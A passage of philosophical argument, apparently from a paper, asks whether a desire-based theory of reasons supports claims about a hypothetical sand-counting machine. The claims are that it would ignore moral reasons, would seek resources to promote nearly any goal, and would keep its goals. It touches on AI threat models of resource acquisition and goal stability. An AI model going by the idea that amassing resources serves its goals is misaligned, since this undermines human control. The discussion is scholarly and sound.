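This theory can also explain much of what people do when they reflect on their goals. Müller and Cannon mention an adult who lets a child win at chess, and a general who gives up a battle to win a war. Both drop one aim for another they care about more, as a desire-based theory recommends. Their example of someone who stops playing chess to deal with a more important moral matter is less clear. She may already have cared about such things, or she may have begun to care because she saw that the matter was important. Value-based theorists would say that people sometimes do begin to care in this way, and it is hard to show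 that they never do.

But neither thesis follows from a desire-based theory. If Schroeder is right that almost any set of desires gives an agent reasons to act morally, a sand-counter that recognised all its reasons would recognise those as well, though it might still have more reason to count sand. The theory also doesn't specify how common different goals are, so we can't infer from it whether acquiring resources would promote nearly all of them.

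It doesn't guarantee that a machine's goals will last, either. A person can lose interest in chess after mastering it without having a reason to, and greater intelligence might affect a machine's goals in a similar way. The sand-counter could then lose interest in sand even though, on a desire-based theory, it never had a reason to.
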